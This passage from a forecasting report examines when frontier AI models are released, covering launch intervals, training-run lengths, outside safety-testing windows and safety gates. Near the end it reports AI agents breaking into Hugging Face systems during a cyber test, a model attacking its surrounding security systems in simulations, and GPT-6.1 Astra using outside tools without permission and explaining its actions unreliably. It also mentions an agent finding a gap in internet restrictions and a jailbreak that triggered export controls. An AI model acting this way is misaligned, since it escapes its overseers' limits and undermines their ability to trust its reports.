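| Google | 74 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Meta | 47 | 5.21 | 4.75 |
| xAI | 23 | 2.94 | 3.03 |

OpenAI's median of 2.57 months is about 78 days, compared with 57 days between its main releases. Some of the difference must come from launches that set no record on a given test, and some from the longer gaps of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's mean is also well above its median, which suggests that a few benchmarks had very long intervals. A long interval can mean that the company made no progress or that nobody ran the test on its new model. Missing results are a particular problem for Meta's figure, since Dave and colleagues had usable Meta results on only 9 of their 20 benchmarks.

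So these intervals are a better guide to how often a company improves than to how often it launches. Dave and colleagues propose using them to simulate launches, with each company releasing at random at its own constant rate, but they didn't do this in their study. OpenAI's launch dates suggest it would be more realistic to assume that the chance of a launch rises with the time since the last one.

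### Why pooled figures mislead

Published figures for the gap between releases are much shorter when they cover the whole industry rather than one company. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship releases of seven companies and finds an average gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. (It also gives the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 29 months, but that is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.) Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a tracker that covers ten companies, and the figure in its title is partly a result of counting more companies.

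The median gap between launches by several companies doesn't show how often any one of them releases a model. Between 5 February and 19 May 2026, launches by four US companies included GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gaps between these nine launches were 0, 12, 2, 14, 34, 8, 7 and 26 days. The median was 10 days, but none of the four companies was releasing a flagship that often.

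A pooled gap is short mainly because it combines releases from several companies. Five companies that each launch every 57 days will together produce a launch every 11.4 days on average. Segreto's count for early 2026, 23 releases from seven companies in half a year, works out to one release per company every 55 days, nearly the same as OpenAI's average. Using the pooled 8-day gap for OpenAI in the constant-hazard formula would give a 98% chance of a launch within 30 days, while OpenAI's own average gives 41%.

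Pooling releases across companies also hides how regular each company's schedule is. When many independent schedules overlap, the combined series looks increasingly like a Poisson process, even if each schedule is quite even (the Palm–Khintchine theorem). A forecaster who tested only the industry series could conclude that launches come at random and miss the regularity, which is the one feature of a company's own schedule that improves on the plain average.

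A trend across all companies also doesn't have to hold for any one of them. Segreto describes the interval as roughly halving repeatedly, but the gaps between OpenAI's releases, if anything, got longer during 2026. Keenable cites another measure, the time between models that took the lead on benchmarks, which fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. OpenAI accounts for 63 of the 223 releases in Keenable's tracker and Anthropic for 27, so an average across companies describes neither of them well.

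Pooled figures, once divided by the number of companies, can give a rough starting point for a company with almost no release history, but they add very little for OpenAI.

### Are version numbers just marketing?

The analysis above treats new generations differently from point releases. A sceptic could object that the developer chooses the version number, and that GPT-6 Astra could just as easily have been called GPT-5.7. If so, the generation table records branding decisions, and there is no reason to expect those to follow a schedule.

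This is partly testable, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability independently of model names. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that are too far apart in capability for any one test. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. The gains below are differences in ECI scores.

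| Step | Type | Days | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | New generation | 877 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Point release | 98 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Point release | 28 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | Point release | 56 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | Point release | 28 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Point release | 49 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 | Point release | 75 | +1.4 |
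| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Point release | 111 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Point release | 73 | +5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Point release | 70 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | New generation | 154 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Point release | 93 | +3.2 |

The table seems at first to count against the sceptic. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, while the next five of OpenAI's point releases gained 8 points in total, an average of 1.6. Gemini 3 Pro also gained more than any point release in the table.

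But GPT-5 replaced o3, not GPT-4, at the top of OpenAI's range. OpenAI had released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in April 2025. Epoch scores o3 at 147.3 and GPT-5 2.7 points higher, a smaller gain than GPT-5.2 made over GPT-5.1 when it came out four months after GPT-5. OpenAI had therefore already released most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 under other names.

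The gains also look much more alike per year than per release. The index rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The two periods are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the first period spans that date. Still, a generation seems to look large mainly because it covers more than two years of progress.

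The gain from each release is uncertain. Epoch's range is 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5 and 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5, so the two overlap even after five releases. A difference of a point or two between consecutive releases could easily be noise.

Anthropic's Fable series gives the sceptic better evidence. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 entered the index at 161, and Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, lists Fable 5.2 at 174. That is a gain of 13 points in five months from two minor releases, more than OpenAI gained in all its releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, and Globaia warns that older scores can shift by a few points. The true gain may therefore be smaller, but even a gain of 8 points would match OpenAI's over that whole run.

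There is less evidence about Astra itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "a new generation of intelligence". Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmark index on a different scale, scored it at 53, up 6 points from GPT-5.6 Sol. That put Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, a point release from two days earlier.

A new generation number doesn't guarantee a large improvement over the developer's last model, and a point release can bring one. The number can still matter to a forecaster because the resolution rules may depend on it. Forecasting a date for GPT-7 therefore involves separate estimates of how often OpenAI launches models and how often a launch gets a new whole number.

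OpenAI has made eight main releases since GPT-5, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, took a new whole number. If that one-in-eight rate holds and launches continue every 57 days, the average wait for GPT-7 from 17 November 2026 is 8 × 57 = 456 days, which ends in February 2028. The gaps between generations gave an estimate of August 2028. The February estimate reflects OpenAI's recent pace, but its one-in-eight rate is based on a single event. If the true rate were one in four, which is also consistent with that record, the average wait would end in early July 2027.

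## How long do training and testing take?

The estimates for GPT-7 so far run from July 2027 to August 2028, and none of them accounts for whether OpenAI has started training it. A forecaster who knows when pretraining began, and how long pretraining and the later stages usually last, can set F(t) to practically zero for every date before the model could be ready. This rules out early dates that a company's launch history would allow, but it helps much less in predicting how long the company will wait once the model works.

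### A limit on the length of a run

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start pretraining now, or wait, get more computing power for the same money, and train for less time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates which start date gives the most computation.

Let T be the deadline, S the start date, and g the yearly rate at which the computing power within the developer's reach grows. If the developer buys its chips at S and runs them until T, the total computation is

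C(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computing power available at time zero. At the best start date, moving S slightly makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

dC/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × (g(T − S) − 1) = 0

T − S = 1/g

The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, whatever the deadline or the budget. Suppose a developer plans a run of L years and considers starting a day later. The delay raises its computing power by a fraction g/365 and cuts its training time by a fraction 1/(365 × L). If L is longer than 1/g, the gain exceeds the loss, and the developer would do better to start later.

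Sevilla and Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, had found in earlier work that the computation in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months. That is a g of 1.31 a year, and 1/1.31 is 0.76 years, or about nine months. (The growth compounds continuously, so a g of 1.31 means multiplying by e^1.31, or about 3.7, every year.)

Most of that growth came from bigger budgets. The answer changes a great deal with what the developer gains by waiting:

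| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues used the second row for their headline estimate of 14 to 15 months. They took their rate of algorithmic progress from a study of image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They suspected that this rate was too low for language models.

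In 2025 Epoch AI redid that row with newer figures. It put algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and the improvement in chips at 1.35, which gives

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

and a longest run of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2. Faster algorithms account for nearly all of the drop from 15 months to 9. The old estimate with rising budgets was also about nine months, but that is a coincidence. Epoch left budgets out of the revision because it thinks that a developer can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run that has already started, and so doesn't have to wait for the money.

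The revision still assumes that the developer buys all its chips at the start. In May 2026 Epoch added to the original article a version in which new chips keep arriving but the training method stays fixed from the first day. In that version, the longest useful run is 10.2 months with the 2022 growth rates. Using the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms in the same equation, with budget growth unchanged, gives about 6.6 months.

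These are limits, and a developer loses surprisingly little by training for much less time. Under the basic formula, a run of length L achieves this share of the greatest possible computation:

gL × e^(1 − gL)

A run of half the best length gets 82% of the computation that a run of the best length would. If better algorithms count as extra computation (g = 1.40), a 90-day run gets about 66%, and a developer could make up the difference by buying 50% more chips. So even if the formula is right, it gives developers little reason to train for nine months, and a forecaster who used nine months as the typical length would probably predict releases far too late.

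### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI also collects the training times that developers have published or that outsiders have been able to estimate. Six of the models in its table used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time (days) | Computation (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 100 | 2.4 |
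| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 104 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 92 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 17 |

All six developers took between 89 and 104 days, with an average of 95. The durations were similar even though the largest run used more than 30 times the computation of the smallest.

It also doesn't fit well with the published trend. Epoch finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and it expects runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. But much of the growth seems to have come before GPT-4. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 64 in 2022. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, computation rose 17-fold while the length of the run stayed flat, so the increase must have come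 from more chips, faster chips or better use of them. Six runs can't rule out that the trend continued afterwards, but they suggest starting a forecast from about three months rather than extrapolating from the early years.

The table has no Anthropic models and no OpenAI models after GPT-4, though forecasters need data on these most. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that it trained Astra in its largest run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at its site in Texas. But a larger run does not necessarily take longer, as Grok 3 shows.

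Some developers have trained models for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi spent 180 days on Falcon-180B in 2023, and LG spent 133 days on a 2025 model. Both models used less computation than any of the six above, so their developers presumably had fewer chips and trained for longer to compensate. Two game-playing systems, OpenAI Five and DreamerV3, took 296 and 272 days, both longer than the 8.6-month limit, but they provide little evidence about the schedule of a commercial language model.

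### Do developers follow the formula?

In 2023, researchers working with Epoch's staff tested the formula on 95 past training runs and concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that it did not describe how developers chose the length of their runs.

They had several reasons. In the formula, developers delay a run to get better chips, but the average run used chips that had been on sale for two and a half years, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers did delay runs for this reason, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, but in nearly every year there was no such relationship. Practitioners told the researchers that chips and algorithms improve too unpredictably to plan around. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so a developer that waits three months will usually find the same ones on sale.

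The formula also wrongly treats chips as worthless once the run ends. The owner then uses them for the next model or rents them out, so buying many chips for a short run is less wasteful than the formula assumes. This should make runs shorter than 1/g, and may partly explain why the six large runs were so short.

The limits held up better than the theory behind them. With updated figures, the strictest limit, which assumes that chips, budgets and algorithms all improve, was 5.4 months, and one run in the sample had lasted six. No run exceeded the looser limits, but this is weak support because many other theories would also predict that nobody trains for a year. The researchers suggested simply using six months, the length of the longest run they had found, as a soft ceiling until 2030.

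In its reply, Epoch still expected a limit of around a year to hold, but it largely gave up the account of how developers decide. It said developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

If developers stop training when further improvement no longer seems worth the delay, the end of a run depends on what rivals are doing, and forecasters can't predict it from the start date alone. Breakdowns add to the uncertainty. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training its OPT model, which shows that failures kept the team from training continuously for more than a day or two. A reasonable estimate for a large run is about three months, with perhaps one chance in ten of more than six, though that probability is a guess.

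### From the end of pretraining to release

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. More recent models seem to have been released much sooner after pretraining ended, though people still use GPT-4 as the standard example.

The best of them is GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. In late March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and that Altman had told staff to expect the model in "a few weeks". OpenAI launched it about a month later, on 23 April.

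The interval was at least a month, but it may have been longer, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long before the memo pretraining had ended. It had probably ended well before Altman wrote to his staff. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, was already examining two versions of GPT-5.5 on 2 April, nine days after the news, and OpenAI could hardly have made a raw pretrained network fit for outside testers in that time. Some Nvidia employees had also used the model for several weeks before launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

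| Model | End of pretraining | Public launch | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | between January and April 2024, or earlier | June 2024, updated October | 2 to 9 months |
| GPT-5.5 | by late March 2026 | April 2026 | at least 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | about July 2026 (outside estimate) | September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

The range in the Claude row is wide because it depends on an ambiguous sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before. He didn't specify whether he meant the June or October version, or whether "trained" included post-training.

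The evidence for the Astra row is weaker still. It comes from an independent tracker page, *GPT 6*, which puts the start of training at about January 2026 and the end of pretraining at about July. OpenAI has confirmed neither date. If both dates are right, Astra's pretraining took about twice as long as any of the six large runs above, and its later stages took far less time than GPT-4's.

Post-training has no fixed length, which makes this interval hard to predict. A developer can stop after a few weeks if the model is good enough, or continue for months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei has described the work as closer to art than science, because a model's intelligence and personality can change unpredictably from one version to the next.

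These figures can also be used to check the GPT-7 estimates, by counting back from a launch date to the start of pretraining. If GPT-7 needs a new pretraining run and launches on 1 July 2027, OpenAI has to start pretraining by 4 March 2027 on the fastest figures, which are 89 days of pretraining and 30 days for everything else. With 95 days of pretraining and two months afterwards, it has to start by late January. If pretraining took the full 8.6 months and the rest took as long as it did for GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to start in March 2026, six months before it released Astra.

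So July 2027 is possible, but each month that passes in early 2027 without a new run makes it less likely. Any delay to the start moves the earliest date by the same amount, so Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next generation matters a lot for forecasts of that model. Outsiders usually can't tell whether OpenAI has started a run, so a forecaster also has to put probabilities on start dates, and the time needed for training and testing narrows the forecast much less.

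### Several releases from one run

The same reasoning does not work for point releases. OpenAI's main releases from December 2025 to November 2026 came 28 to 77 days apart, and the shortest of the six large runs took 89 days, so OpenAI cannot have done a run that long for each release, one after another. It must have overlapped its runs, used much shorter ones, or built several releases on the same pretrained model.

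Building on the same model is simple in principle. The developer saves the network's weights when pretraining ends, and can apply more reinforcement learning to that copy at any time, with new tasks or better ways of scoring the answers. Each saved version, or checkpoint, is a possible product. Checkpoints can be ready within days of each other. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January.

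GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the result of more post-training on an existing base model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it came nearly two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. For part of that time, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable systems. That left too little time to start and finish a large pretraining run, though OpenAI may already have had another run under way. Companies rarely confirm whether a new model was built on an existing base.

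In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) took the quick succession of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as a sign of fierce competition among the leading companies. Competition may explain why they want to release so often, but they can keep up this pace because they reuse the pretrained model. Competition was also fierce in 2023, when new flagships didn't come out every two months.

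A forecast of the next main release needs almost no allowance for pretraining, because the developer may already have a suitable base and a candidate in testing. If the model requires a new base, the forecast needs to allow at least four months from the start of the pretraining run. Forecasters can't tell from a version number whether a model will need a new base. GPT-5.5, a point release, had a newly pretrained base, if the reports about Spud are right. OpenAI could also give the name GPT-7 to a heavily post-trained version of an older base, in which case the March 2027 cutoff above would not apply.

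### Runs that lead nowhere

Finishing a training run doesn't commit a developer to releasing the model. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 during 2024. In November 2024, The Decoder reported that Amodei would promise only that it would arrive "at some point", and by February 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares new Claude hybrid LLMs with reasoning capability* described it as indefinitely delayed. Anthropic released its next Opus model in May 2025 as Opus 4, so a contract on the release of Opus 3.5 would never have paid out.

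Anthropic's reason for dropping it isn't clear. Improvements in smaller models may have played a part, since Amodei said the company's small, cheap Haiku 3.5 already matched the original Opus 3. When smaller models improve that fast, a large one has to be much better to justify what it costs to run, and a model that would have looked good when its training was planned may not be worth selling a year later. Anthropic was also moving towards models that reason at length before answering, so an Opus without that ability could have seemed outdated at release.

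A developer with a disappointing model can also release it under a more modest name. OpenAI still hadn't settled Astra's name about six weeks before launch. By then its staff must have known roughly how good the model was, and OpenAI could have called a weaker one GPT-5.7. Forecasting the name early in training therefore also requires forecasting how well training will go.

Both risks are larger early on. Before pretraining is finished, a model can still disappoint, be overtaken by a cheaper one, or lose its name to another model. Once outside testers have it, most of these dangers have passed, though a bad test result can still stop it, as happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. The probability of no release should fall as a model passes each of these stages and rise when time passes without any sign of progress.

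### How long outside testers get

Outside testers look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before a launch. They include METR, a research organisation that measures what models can do without human help, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety, at launch, and this sometimes includes how long the testers had.

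miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered these statements with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. The main entries since late 2024 are these:

| Model | Launch | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
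| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

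The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. No entry in the table reaches 20 business days, which is four calendar weeks.

GPT-5 comes closest to the European figure. METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks and 20 working days before the launch on 7 August. But METR's work took three of those weeks, and it isn't clear whether its access lasted until the launch. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the European figure.

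Outside testers had much longer with early models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and GPT-4o's testers had access to various versions for about ten weeks. But much of that work happened during development, whereas METR and the UK institute usually get something close to the final product, so these figures don't show that testing time has shrunk from months to days. The table also covers only cases in which somebody disclosed the length of testing, and these may not be typical.

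### Does testing set the launch date?

If routine testing set the release date, a developer would finish the model, give it to testers and launch once it had their results. Forecasters could add a fixed testing period to the date post-training ends, and a tester who needed two more weeks would delay the launch by about that long. Alternatively, the developer may choose the date first, and testers do what they can in the time left.

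The record mostly supports the second explanation. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February anyway. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its own outside testers, who it says confirmed that the safeguards worked. The UK institute also did not finish testing how easily GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring while carrying out tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had only a "limited amount of testing time".

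None of these launches appears to have waited for the missing work. The testing periods in the table also don't match how much there was to test. By Epoch's capability index, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor about as much as Opus 4.5 had, but the UK institute had three working days to test it, compared with eight days for Opus 4.5. Anthropic described the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". This is what one would expect if someone else set the testers' schedule.

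GPT-5 is the best example for the view that developers wait for test results before releasing a model. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI launched the model six days later. OpenAI may have been waiting for the results, but it could also have planned the 7 August launch first and scheduled the testing to fit, so the order of events is weak evidence either way.

A stronger objection is that outside tests are only a small part of all testing. Developers also run their own tests during post-training and seldom publish how long these take. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a version had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use inside the company. Such tests can delay development long before outsiders see the model, and the interval between pretraining and release would include that time without showing how long it was.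 Some of the one to two months estimated for Astra could well be testing time that OpenAI could not shorten.

It seems likely that developers shorten outside testing to meet a launch date, and that their own required tests limit how early they can launch. A bad test result can also stop a launch that was otherwise on time. Forecasters should therefore not add four weeks for outside testing to a plausible launch date, but they should account separately for the risk of a bad result.

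Outside testers' access to a model is a very good sign of when it will launch. The time from the earliest precisely dated access to launch was 7 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9 for o1-preview, 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, 21 for GPT-5.5 and 28 for GPT-5. The median is 11.5 days. This list includes only models that launched, so it leaves out any that failed their tests. The access dates also usually become public only with the system card, which is too late to help a forecast. A leak that testers have a near-final model would still justify putting most of the probability on a launch within the next four weeks.

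A strict 20-day rule would have delayed five of these six releases. If each developer had given testers 28 calendar days before launch and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would have come out on the same day, GPT-5.5 a week later, and the other four 16 to 21 days later. Delays of that length are enough to change how a contract with an end-of-month deadline resolves, but they are small compared with the uncertainty about when a training run started or how long post-training will take.

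## When do safety decisions delay or stop a release?

Routine testing seldom changes a launch date, but a developer or a government can delay a release by months, restrict it or stop it on safety or security grounds. A point at which they can do this is called a safety gate. In 2026, decisions at safety gates kept one Anthropic model from the general public, took another offline for nearly three weeks, and led OpenAI to drop a release planned for October.

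### How a capability threshold works

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary protections. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards, and the company holds the release until it judges them sufficient.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In cybersecurity, it rates a model Critical, one step above High, if the model meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

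- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and write working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI can tighten its controls on a model before it has settled the model's risk rating. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and immediately tightened its controls. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

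The required safeguards address the risk that people will use the model to attack computer systems and the risk that the model will take harmful actions nobody asked for. The second risk also exists inside the company, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Reaching a threshold can therefore slow training before the model is finished.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model at the third level could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make or use biological weapons. If the safeguards for that level weren't ready, the policy called for a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its launch. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 that the model might be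 at the third level. They tested it for almost a week and concluded that it wasn't, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. Checking a model against a safety threshold can therefore delay its release by a few days even when the model turns out to be below it.

How much time a company loses depends on what else it still has to do. Let M be the date on which the model would otherwise have been ready, and R the date on which the company judges the safeguards sufficient. Then

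days lost = max(0, R − M)

Suppose the safeguards need another 25 days of work. That delays the release by 25 days if the model is finished, by 10 days if it still needs 15 days of post-training, and not at all if it still needs 30.

A company can also start work on safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was already strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, with no publicly known delay. When a model is reported to have reached a threshold, it is therefore hard to estimate how many days the release will be delayed without knowing how far the work on safeguards has progressed.

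### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release and wanted to give those companies time to strengthen their defences.

The public waited about two months for the related Fable 5, but Amodei counts a longer delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of Anthropic, cites his October statement that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Four months may be right, but nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have launched Mythos, and Amodei has a reason to stress how much caution set the company back.

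A US Commerce Department directive took Fable 5 offline in June. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, required an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even its own foreign employees, and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

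The cause was a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports the government's account that a trusted partner had found the method. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic agreed that this was the trigger but disagreed about how serious it was. It said the letter gave no details, but the method it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

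Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted US organisations. Neither side explained which technical changes, if any, had led to that decision, so forecasters have little basis for predicting what would end another suspension.

It also shows that testing with the government before a launch doesn't guarantee that the government will accept the result. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others in the weeks before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop practically all new launches.

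Within two weeks, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, but objected to this becoming the normal procedure. The 13-day wait for general availability may overstate the delay caused by the request, since OpenAI might have staged the launch anyway.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra before it knew how capable the model was. In July its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while staff secured the systems used for training. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls.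 A significant number of the paused jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

The later tests seem to have left little doubt about the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led test, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser as soon as the browser opened a file.

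OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of the conditions behind the July incident, with the normal safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI gave no passing score for these tests, so an outsider could not have worked out the date of the decision even with every result.

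When Astra's rollout began on 3 September, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Almost no one would have had access to those functions on the day a contract on Astra's public release paid out.

Astra's rollout came 27 days after the first warning, so the August finding could have delayed it by at most that long. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but does not say by how much. Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's average gap was 57 days, so the launch history shows no sign of a delay. Without the gate, Astra might have come in mid-August. A forecast based on past intervals would have been about right, perhaps because a safety delay offset an unusually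 fast schedule.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had aimed to release the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable when explaining what it had done.

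OpenAI's stated reasons did not involve a capability threshold. A behavioural fault in one version is much harder to anticipate than a threshold, which a company and sometimes outsiders can see coming as its models improve. In this case, the public learned of the fault only days before the month in which OpenAI had hoped to launch.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed, while Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* described it as cancelled. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI never released a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but it planned to keep refining the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Subscribers got their next Astra 17 to 47 days later than the October target.

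OpenAI says the GPT-6.1 decision was separate from its September pause in training, which it ordered after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions. The pause could still have delayed GPT-6.2. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, with the models cut off from the internet.

### What Anthropic postponed in November

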